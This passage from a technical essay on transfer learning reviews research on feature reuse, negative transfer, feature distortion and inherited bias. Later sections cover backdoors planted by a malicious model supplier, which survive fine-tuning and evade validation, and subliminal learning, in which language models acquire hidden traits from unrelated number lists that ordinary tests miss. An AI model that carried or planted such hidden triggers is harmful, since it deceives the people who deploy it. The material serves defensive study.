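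Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics that shuffling preserves, such as the distribution of pixel values. Pretraining might also help by leaving the weights at a scale that makes any training easier. Raghu and colleagues' results with rescaled random weights suggest this explanation, and the shuffling experiment doesn't rule it out.

When fine-tuning started from earlier stages of ImageNet training, accuracy on drawings gained little from pretraining beyond the tenth pass through ImageNet, but accuracy on photographs and clipart kept improving until about the sixtieth. Fine-tuning speed had largely stopped improving by the tenth pass, so some benefits of pretraining appear long before others.

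If two models use the same inherited features, we might expect them to make the same mistakes. The table shows how often pairs of models were wrong on the same clipart images. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the number of images both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong.

| Pair of models | Only one wrong | Both wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both fine-tuned** | 1,203 | 3,165 | 72% |
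| **Both from scratch** | 1,631 | 5,359 | 77% |
| **One of each** | 3,461 | 3,263 | 49% |

Two fine-tuned models disagree about fewer images than two from-scratch models, as Neyshabur and colleagues emphasise, but the from-scratch models made many more mistakes and had a larger share of them in common. The share for the mixed pair is low partly because its two models differ in accuracy. Even if the from-scratch model had repeated every mistake the fine-tuned one made, the share would have been only 61%.

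The comparison on CheXpert is fairer because the two kinds of model differed in accuracy by less than three points on each condition. Fine-tuned pairs shared a higher percentage of their mistakes on all five conditions, but the differences were modest, such as 76% against 70% on one condition, so shared mistakes are weak evidence that two models inherited the same features.

### Models that stay in one region

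The weights give stronger evidence that pretraining still affects the finished model. On clipart, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned models was 178, compared with 822 for two models trained from scratch. On CheXpert the difference was much smaller, with a distance of 200 for the fine-tuned models and 255 for those trained from scratch.

Neyshabur and colleagues then mixed the weights of two models, $\Theta$ and $\tilde\Theta$, in varying proportions:

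$$\Theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\Theta+\lambda\tilde\Theta,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, every weight is the average of the two. Averaging two good networks usually produces a bad one, because they can arrange their computations in incompatible ways. Accuracy fell sharply between two models trained from scratch, even when they had started from identical random weights. Between two fine-tuned models, accuracy generally did not drop, and some mixtures did slightly better than either original. The same was true when one model had been fine-tuned on clipart and the other on photographs.

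Fine-tuned models therefore tend to share a basin, which the paper defines by three conditions. The loss must vary little within the basin, rise when random noise moves the weights out of it, and rise when the weights leave it along a line through two points inside it. For two models fine-tuned on photographs, the average error in the basin was 21.1%, and the error at a typical point was within about 0.4 percentage points of that.

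Models with the same starting point can still end up in separate basins, as the hundred copies of BERT did. When models do share a basin, that shows pretraining influenced where they ended up, but not which features they use.

### Comparing features with centred kernel alignment

Comparing the features of two networks is difficult because the same information can be spread across their units in different ways. An edge detector in one network might correspond to a combination of five units in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this comparison. CKA checks whether examples that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other, which doesn't require matching individual units.

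Let $X$ be a table of one layer's activity with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same for a layer of the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the simplest version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if we rotate one network's activity or multiply all of it by the same number.

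For example, suppose two networks look at the same four X-rays. Network A has one unit that detects fluid in the lungs and another that detects which of two scanners took the image. Network B has only a fluid detector:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $Y^\top X=(4\;\;0)$, whose squared entries add up to 16. $X^\top X$ has two entries of 4 and two of 0, so its norm is $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.66$, and $Y^\top Y=4$. CKA is therefore $16/(5.66\times 4)\approx 0.71$.

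If the scanner unit were a tenth as strong, CKA would rise to 0.99995, although B still couldn't detect the scanner. A's next layer could multiply the weak signal by ten and rely on the scanner as much as before. High similarity therefore doesn't rule out an important difference, such as a shortcut that only one of the networks uses.

Neyshabur and colleagues used CKA to compare their CheXpert models at five depths, from the first layer to the last block of layers.

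| | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned and original pretrained** | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| **Two fine-tuned** | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| **Two from scratch** | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

They conclude that fine-tuned models reuse the same features. The first row also shows that fine-tuned features differ more from the ImageNet ones in deeper layers, which fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that later layers are more specialised.

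This argument needs the from-scratch row because networks can develop similar features independently. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer in one network, they used CKA to find the most similar layer in another, and it was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related dataset CIFAR-100 also had similar early layers, though neither started from the other's weights. A hospital might therefore find ImageNet-like edge detectors in a classifier that was never trained on ImageNet.

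The two papers' results are hard to reconcile. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between independently trained networks approached 1 as the networks became wider, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues found almost no similarity between their from-scratch models. The two studies used different networks and images, and may have estimated CKA differently, but it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

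The choice of estimator can affect how similar two networks appear. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual estimator can exaggerate similarity when there are few examples, while a corrected one gives about zero when agreement is at chance level. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular estimator can give very low values for perfectly aligned networks if researchers record only some of the inputs and units.

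CKA can also change greatly while a model's behaviour hardly changes, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which moving a single example in one of two identical sets of activations brought CKA almost to zero, though the classes remained just as easy to separate.

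### Similar activity, different answers

A small calculation shows how a network's internal activity and its answers can come apart. Suppose a network has two layers and simply multiplies its input by two matrices, so that its output is $W_2W_1x$ and its internal activity is $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)x$$

The network on the right gives the same answers but has different internal activity, $MW_1x$. If we change only $W_2$, the internal activity stays the same and the answers change.

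*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses networks of this kind and finds that they can be similar in activity without being similar in function, and vice versa. But it also finds that a network has much less freedom, and must use representations specific to its task, if it has to keep working when noise disturbs its weights.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a more one-sided relationship. In its experiments, networks with very similar activity nearly always had similar function, but networks with similar function often had quite different activity. The disagreement may depend on whether "function" means the answers a network gives or the answers a simple predictor could extract from its activity.

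Researchers can test function more directly with model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer. Yosinski and colleagues transplanted layers in a similar way but retrained all the later ones. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds CKA harder to interpret than stitching because CKA values have no intuitive meaning. An accuracy of 60% after stitching, by contrast, measures how well the later layers can use the features they receive.

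### Which layers medical networks reuse

Raghu and colleagues found that rescaled random weights could provide much of the benefit of pretraining. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022) repeated this comparison on five medical datasets. They included DeiT, a vision transformer that, unlike ResNet-50, has few built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels belong together.

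| | Random start | Rescaled random | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, 3,662 retina images** | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| **DeiT, 3,662 retina images** | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| **ResNet-50, 327,680 lymph-node images** | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| **DeiT, 327,680 lymph-node images** | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

The retina scores measure agreement with the correct severity grades, and the lymph-node scores are AUCs. On the lymph-node images, ResNet-50 gained little from pretraining, and the rescaled weights produced nearly all of that gain. On the retina images, they produced only 7% of its gain. DeiT needed the real ImageNet weights on both datasets. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that Raghu and colleagues had found a special case, in which the dataset is large and unlike ImageNet and the network has strong built-in assumptions.

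To find where the useful features were, researchers copied ImageNet weights into the early part of a network and put rescaled random weights in the rest. DeiT's performance jumped once a few early blocks had ImageNet weights. In a separate test, its first five blocks did about as well as all twelve. Each copied block helped ResNet-50 a little on small datasets, but copying hardly helped on large ones.

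The CKA scores were broadly consistent with this. DeiT's early and middle layers changed least during fine-tuning, while ResNet-50 stayed similar to its ImageNet version in all but its last layers. However, ResNet-50 also learned many similar features when it started from rescaled random weights, so its CKA scores are weaker evidence that it inherited features than its performance with and without the copied blocks.

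### Undoing part of the training

A more direct test is to reset one layer of the fine-tuned network to its pretrained weights and leave the other layers unchanged. If accuracy holds, the pretrained weights were good enough for that layer, whereas a collapse means the network depended on what fine-tuning had changed there.

Matsoukas and colleagues found that networks that started from ImageNet weights generally withstood these resets better than networks that started from rescaled random weights. The difference was smallest for ResNet-50 on the lymph-node images and CheXpert, where pretraining had helped least. ResNet-50 was vulnerable to resets in its final layers and where it changes the scale of the image, while DeiT was robust in almost all its layers.

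Accuracy could also hold because the network barely uses the layer. ResNet-50 has connections that carry information past each block, for example, so a block could contribute very little. Resetting the same layer to random weights helps to separate the two explanations:

| Reset to pretrained weights | Reset to random weights | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Little change** | Large drop | The network uses the layer much as it inherited it |
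| **Large drop** | Large drop | The network uses the layer but needs what fine-tuning changed |
| **Little change** | Little change | The network hardly uses the layer, or another part compensates |

A full reset is a crude change, and a layer might work perfectly well partway back to its starting weights. Module criticality, a measure that Neyshabur and colleagues adapted from earlier work, takes this into account. A module is a layer or a block of layers. Write $\theta_i^0$ for its starting weights, $\theta_i^F$ for its final weights, and $\theta_i^\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_i^0+\alpha\theta_i^F$ for a mixture. Its criticality is

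$$\mu_i=\min_{0\le\alpha,\sigma\le1}\left\{\frac{\alpha^2\lVert\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\;:\;\text{average loss with }\theta_i^\alpha+u\text{ is at most }\epsilon\right\}$$

where $u$ is random noise of size $\sigma$ and the other modules keep their final weights. A module has low criticality if it still works close to its starting weights and under a lot of noise.

Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training, so distance alone cannot distinguish them. One still works when $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, which gives $0.01\times100/0.25=4$. The other works only when $\alpha$ is at least 0.9 and $\sigma$ is at most 0.1, which gives $0.81\times100/0.01=8{,}100$.

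On CheXpert, modules closer to the output were generally more critical, though the first layer was critical too. The final layer of the fine-tuned model was critical, as expected, because it started from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues take the overall pattern as further evidence that networks reuse early features and adapt later ones.

### Removing features and tracing circuits

Resets apply to whole layers, which may contain thousands of features. To test one feature, researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its activity with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the classifier gets worse at detecting fluid when they ablate an inherited edge detector, it was using that detector. If nothing changes, the classifier may have a second edge detector that takes over, which is the problem of interchangeable causes again. Ablation can also make an unused feature seem important,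 because setting a unit to zero may create a pattern of activity that the later layers never received during training.

In language models, researchers also look for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a particular task. They often use activation patching to find them. Suppose a model reads "The key is in box A and the letter is in box B. Box B contains the". Researchers copy one component's activity into this run from another run in which the two objects have swapped places. If the model now answers "key", that component was carrying information about where the objects are.

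Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used patching on this kind of task in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They compared a Llama model with versions that had become better at tracking objects after fine-tuning on other material, including mathematics. Largely the same circuit tracked the objects in all of them. The researchers copied activity from one model to another and traced most of the improvement to better handling of information about each object's position. This is stronger evidence of reuse than a high CKA score, because it identifies components that change the answer.

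Fine-tuning can also hide an ability without removing it. In the small, controlled experiments reported in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely removed a model's existing abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the model used them. Testing only the model's answers would have suggested that an ability was gone, but a little further training could bring it back.

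Both studies covered abilities that were already present before fine-tuning, so their results don't show how often fine-tuning creates new circuits for skills a model lacked.

### Reuse that depends on a coincidence

Even when a network clearly uses an inherited feature, the feature may be useful only because of a coincidence in the data. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations in the reuse of pre-trained models*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. Alice trains a network to tell cats from dogs. Bob freezes it, retrains the last layer to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and gets excellent results. He may be lucky, since people photograph dogs outdoors more often than they photograph cats outdoors.

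To control the coincidence, Mohamud and Brink placed two pictures of digits side by side. Alice's network learned to name the left digit, and Bob reused it to name the right one. With probability $\beta$, the right digit was a copy of the left digit's label, and otherwise it was random. The two labels therefore matched with probability

$$\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{10}$$

which is 55% when $\beta=0.5$. Bob's accuracy rose steadily with $\beta$.

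When $\beta=0$, the left digit gave no information about the right one, but Bob still got more than the 10% expected by chance. The random starting weights in Alice's network passed on some information about the right digit, and training never fully erased it. Even when Mohamud and Brink set the weights for Bob's half of the picture to zero before Alice's training, small changes during training let some information through, and Bob scored between 19% and 69%, depending on the type of digits. Good results with frozen layers therefore don't prove that the network learned anything relevant from the source task.

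Mohamud and Brink found the same pattern in photographs. Without retraining, a network trained to tell cats from dogs was very good at separating camels from beds and cattle from beds, but slightly worse than chance at separating coffee from coins. They suspect the network was using the difference between outdoor and indoor scenes.

An ablation could confirm that suspicion if researchers had identified the relevant features, but it would not show how the network handles a camel in a stable. These methods all measure a network on some set of inputs. If every camel in that set stands outdoors, a feature for sand and sky can closely resemble its pretrained version, survive a reset and prove essential when ablated, even though it would fail on a camel photographed indoors.

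## Faults that appear when the source does not match deployment

A pretrained network can pass on faults along with its features. Some lower accuracy on the target data, but engineers notice only if they have another model to compare with. Others stay hidden until the system receives inputs that the target data didn't include.

### A source that makes the model worse

Pratt's speech networks, which ended up less accurate with the source than without it, showed negative transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it by comparing two errors. Let $A$ be a training algorithm, $S$ the source data, $T$ the target data and $R_T$ the error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

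$$R_T\big(A(S,T)\big) > R_T\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

The left side minus the right is the negative transfer gap, which is positive when the source does harm.

The comparison uses the same algorithm with and without the source data. If engineers compared their model with the best possible model trained on target data alone, they might blame the source for errors caused by a weak algorithm. If they used the best possible algorithm on both sides, no source could do harm, because the best algorithm would do at least as well as one that ignores the source.

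Wang and colleagues found that the gap depends on the algorithm, how much the source differs from the target, and the amount of labelled target data. In one experiment, a network sorted photographs of office objects into 31 categories. The source was product pictures from Amazon, and the target was pictures from a single-lens reflex camera. The researchers degraded the source by adding noise to some of its pictures and giving random labels to an equal number, chosen separately. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

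| Target training pictures with labels | Clean source | 30% corrupted | 70% corrupted | 90% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| **10%** | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| **30%** | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| **50%** | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

A source that helps at the start of a project can become harmful as engineers collect more target labels. Without target labels, even a badly corrupted source helped, because a model trained without it could only guess. But with half of the target pictures labelled, the clean Amazon pictures lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

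Wrong labels seem to do more damage than noisy pictures. Wang and colleagues tested a source of webcam pictures, which are very similar to the target. When they added noise to every source picture but kept the correct labels, the source still raised accuracy by 6.5 points with 30% of the target labelled. When they added noise to 90% of the source pictures and gave 90% random labels, the source lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, wrong source labels raise $\lambda$, the term that nobody can measure without target labels.

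The source's effect also depended on the algorithm. Across eight tasks with partly corrupted sources, the average effect ranged among six neural-network methods from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.7 points.

An ordinary target test measures only how well the model performs when trained with the source, not how well it would have performed without it. With 70% corruption and half of the target labelled, the network got 70.6% of the camera pictures right, which might look acceptable for 31 categories. The same method without the Amazon pictures got about 89%. Engineers can find this fault by also training a model without the source, but they have to decide which source to remove. All of these office-object models started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison measured the effect of the Amazon pictures but did not show whether ImageNet had helped.

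Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm by weighting each source example. A second network estimates the probability $D$ that a picture and its label came from the target, and the example's weight is $D/(1-D)$. An example with $D=0.5$ gets a weight of 1, and one with $D=0.2$ gets 0.25. With 90% corruption and 30% of the target labelled, weighting raised accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6% and removed the negative transfer. With no target labels, accuracy rose only from 12.9% to 13.2%. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty methods for overcoming the problem, including ways to estimate how similar two domains are.

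### Features that fine-tuning leaves out of line

Fine-tuning can also damage good features that a model learned from the source. Kumar and colleagues explained this in 2022 using a simple linear network.

Suppose two signs on an X-ray each add the same amount to the severity of a disease, so the correct answer is $y=x_1+x_2$. The model is

$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

where $v$ is the head and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the feature weights. Pretraining has produced perfect features, $b_1=b_2=1$. In the target X-rays, however, only the first sign ever appears.

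A linear probe keeps the feature weights fixed and raises $v$ from 0 to 1. The model then handles the second sign correctly, although the target data contained no example of it.

Full fine-tuning also starts with $v=0$, but it changes the head and the features together:

1. The model's answers are too low, so training raises $v$ and $b_1$.
2. The second sign is always absent, so $b_2$ never changes.
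3. Training stops when $v\,b_1=1$, since the model now gets every target X-ray right.

If the updates are small, $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends with $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. For the second sign, the model predicts $v\,b_2\approx0.79$ instead of the correct answer, 1. The head has adjusted to the larger $b_1$ and no longer fits the unchanged $b_2$. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

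If $v$ had started at 1, the model would have made no errors on the target X-rays, so fine-tuning would have changed nothing. This suggests fixing the problem by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from the probe's head. The table shows the three methods' average accuracy and their accuracy on two of the individual datasets.

| | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
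|---|---|---|---|
| **Data like the training data, six datasets** | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| **Data unlike it, ten datasets** | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| **Trained on sketches, tested on sketches** | 84.5% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| **Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clipart and paintings** | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| **Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on North America** | 56.5% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
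| **Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe** | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

A developer with only North American satellite images would choose full fine-tuning, which scored about 7 points higher than the probe on images from that region. On images from Africa and Europe, it scored nearly 5 points lower than the probe. The ordinary target test doesn't detect this fault because, as in the X-ray example, the errors lie in directions that the target data don't cover.

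Stopping fine-tuning early doesn't solve the problem. For a linear network with perfect features and a random head, Kumar and colleagues prove that some error on unfamiliar inputs remains at every point in training. When they used the unfamiliar test data to choose when to stop fine-tuning real networks, accuracy averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

The theory assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the new inputs are very different. Fine-tuning did better than the probe on two test sets built to closely resemble the original data, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were poor.

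Engineers can look for feature distortion without labels by measuring how far each input's features move during fine-tuning. On one set of animal pictures, the average movement was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but fairly small, so it would be hard to tell from this measurement how much accuracy the model had lost. The two-stage method moved the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

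### Biases that survive clean target data

The directions that fine-tuning doesn't reach can also contain a bias. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier that has weights $w$. For a target example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, one training step is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Every change to the weights is a multiple of some target input. If the source taught the classifier to rely on a detail that no target input contains, fine-tuning leaves that weight as it was.

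Real networks showed a similar effect. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared with every dog but with no cat. They fine-tuned it on photographs without people. A person in the photograph still affected its answers, whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network. Testing on more photographs without people could not have revealed this effect.

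A second experiment used a source dataset of faces in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young, so the network learned to use gender as a clue to age. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women left the bias in place. The researchers then froze the features and retrained the last layer on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each age group, but the network was still more likely to classify men as old than women.

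The last layer may have been unable to correct the association between age and gender. If the network's best feature for age also responds to male faces, a new last layer that uses this feature will pick up some of that association. With balanced training data, gender doesn't help the layer predict age, but balancing the data can't separate the two inside a frozen feature.

Salman and colleagues also planted an artificial bias in ImageNet so they could control its strength. Balanced target data fully removed the bias when they fine-tuned the whole network, but not when they kept the features frozen. This works only if the biasing feature appears in the target data, so a developer has to know about it or include it by luck. More surprisingly, the bias persisted even when it affected only a small part of the source data, and making it more common there did not consistently make the final model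 more sensitive to it.

A pretrained network can pass on faults that nobody planted in it. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and networks trained on it associate yellow circles with that class. CIFAR-10 has no such class, but when Salman and colleagues added yellow circles to its test images, the circles shifted the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet. They had little effect on a network trained from scratch. A chain-link pattern, from ImageNet's fence class, produced the same result.

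Comparison with a network trained from scratch helps detect an inherited bias, because it shows how much the added pattern disturbs a model that never saw the source. Testers can repeat the comparison for any feature they can add to a picture, but they have to think of the feature first. An association between gender and age is harder to guess from the source's class names than one involving tennis balls.

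### Hidden triggers

Someone who supplies a pretrained network can also plant a fault on purpose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a malicious trainer can produce a network that performs very well on the user's training and validation examples but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. Such a fault is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called a trigger.

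A backdoor can survive when the user adapts the network to a new task. Salman and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues found this for triggers absent from the target data. In their own experiments with planted biases, retraining the whole network usually weakened the effect without removing it. A backdoor survives for the same reason as an accidental bias, which is that ordinary target examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to it.

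The user's validation test fails for the same reason. Like the rival rules that defeat active learning, a backdoored network can match a correct one on every input the user tries. A user who knew the trigger could add it to test pictures, as Salman and colleagues did with yellow circles, or include it evenly in the fine-tuning data. But an attacker will choose a trigger that the user is unlikely to guess.

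### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, the fault transfers through the weights or through related source examples. However, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reported that a language model could acquire a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437 and 362, for example, it might write 654, 823 and 571. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these lists. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

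An ordinary test on new number lists would not reveal the fault, because the student does that task well. Reading the data would not help much either, since the lists contain no words.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the argument: copying the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the student starts at weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has moved a short distance $\Delta$ away, to $\theta_0+\Delta$. On some input, let $g$ be the gradient of an output, which measures how the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g^\top\Delta$. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student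 by

$$s=\eta\,(g^\top\Delta)\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s^\top\Delta=\eta\,(g^\top\Delta)^2\ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different weights, $\Delta$ is no longer small and the approximation fails.

Moving towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait, because the step may change other things. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case where the connection can be followed. A network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra "ghost" outputs that nobody trains. The teacher learns to recognise digits, which changes the layers that both sets of outputs share. The student learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. It then recognises digits much better than chance, although it has never seen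 one.

For one training step each, they find that the student's digit scores change by approximately

$$\Delta z\approx \eta\,\eta_T\,MM^\top(-\nabla\ell)$$

Here $-\nabla\ell$ is the direction that would reduce the teacher's error on a digit, and $M$ describes how training on the ghost outputs affects the digit scores. A matrix of the form $MM^\top$ can't reverse a direction, so the student's change either helps or does nothing. $M$ has one column for each ghost output, so having only a few limits how much of the direction can reach the student. The guarantee weakens over the many steps of real training, as the models move away from their common starting point.

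### Disputes over subliminal learning

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how general the effect was. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that it came from LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million for full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

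Feng and colleagues traced this pattern to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning and every rank they tested produced strong transfer.

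Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a few thousand lists, but that this becomes harder as the number grows. Acquiring the teacher's preference may then be the simpler way to fit them all. This would also explain why penalties for moving far from the original weights increased transfer, even though developers often use such penalties to limit unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.

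Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that a test can miss a trait if it uses a different system prompt from the one used in training. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. They trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same prompt, it answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time. With no system prompt the figure was 13.0%, and with one that called it Qwen, the model's real name, it was 0.9%. Before fine-tuning, it had been 8.9%. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have found no sign of the trait.

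A trait can also go undetected because of the form of the question. Feng and colleagues report that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests, such as for a story. They recommend testing with both kinds of prompt.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, looked for the trait in the training data instead. They biased their teacher models by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the models' internal activity. They then took an unbiased model, froze its weights and trained a new vector to make it reproduce the number lists the teacher had generated. The new vector closely resembled the original. When they added it to the model's activity on neutral prompts, another model could describe the bias from the answers. A developer could in principle use this method to inspect a dataset before training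 on it. Because the original bias was itself a vector, the method may work less well for traits with a more complicated form. In their experiments, the bias also passed to students under full fine-tuning.

### Larger models and different pretraining

If the trait passed only between copies of one model, a developer could avoid it by using a teacher from another family. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 160 million parameters. They trained many students with different settings and compared each with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students in percentage points.

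| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Same pretrained model** | 97% | 35.3 |
| **Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data** | 47% | 6.0 |
| **Different starting weights, same order** | 16% | 1.9 |
| **Different starting weights and order** | 19% | 0.8 |
| **Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters)** | 18% | 1.9 |

A shared start therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The medians leave out students that showed no clear effect, so typical transfer between different models was even weaker. Exceptions included a rise of 61.1 points between models with different starting weights and data order. The strongest exceptions often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

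Tang and colleagues found that the PolyPythias models released for comparing starting weights did not have different starting weights. They had to retrain two models themselves to make the comparison.

Changing the pretraining text also reduced transfer without preventing it. Among OLMo models with a billion parameters, 86% of students beat every control when they shared the teacher's pretrained model, with a median rise of 9.6 points. When both the text and the starting weights differed, 37% did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. The experiment did not test whether more varied pretraining text makes a model safer.

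Larger models also acquired a preference from a smaller one in a second set of experiments, in which students wrote their own text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, which included Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest Pythia passed it to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. The evidence about size is limited because it comes from one preference in one model family.

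Further pretraining made the problem worse. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment on released copies of the small Pythia models from a range of points in pretraining. Transfer was weak at first and then rose sharply, at different points in different models. By pairing teachers and students from different points, they found that a model's ability to pass on a preference and its ability to acquire one both grew during pretraining, but not always at the same time. A model that acquires little from a copy of itself may therefore acquire much more from a different teacher.

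These results concern simple preferences and can't be applied to the other faults. The experiments on negative transfer, feature distortion and inherited bias date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly used image networks with tens of millions of parameters. Kumar and colleagues did vary the quality of pretraining. With weaker pretrained features, fine-tuning could beat the linear probe on unfamiliar inputs, but with better features it usually did worse. Better pretraining may therefore raise overall accuracy while also increasing the damage that fine-tuning can do to the features.

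## Training on problems that can be checked for use on problems that cannot

Developers now do much of a language model's later training on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. They also want the model to do work that nobody can grade reliably, such as judging how much a set of experiments proves. If they trust it with that work because it does well on the graded problems, they depend on transfer in the evidential sense. Christiano doubted this kind of step in 2016.

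Researchers study this step with two kinds of experiment. In easy-to-hard studies, they train a model on easy questions with correct answers, then test it on hard ones. In weak-to-strong studies, they train a strong model on answers from a weaker model, some of which are wrong.

### From third-grade science to college questions

Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level physics and computer science. They measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. Some versions learned from easy questions and others from hard ones, and all of them took the same hard test. The researchers then calculated the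 supervision gap recovered:

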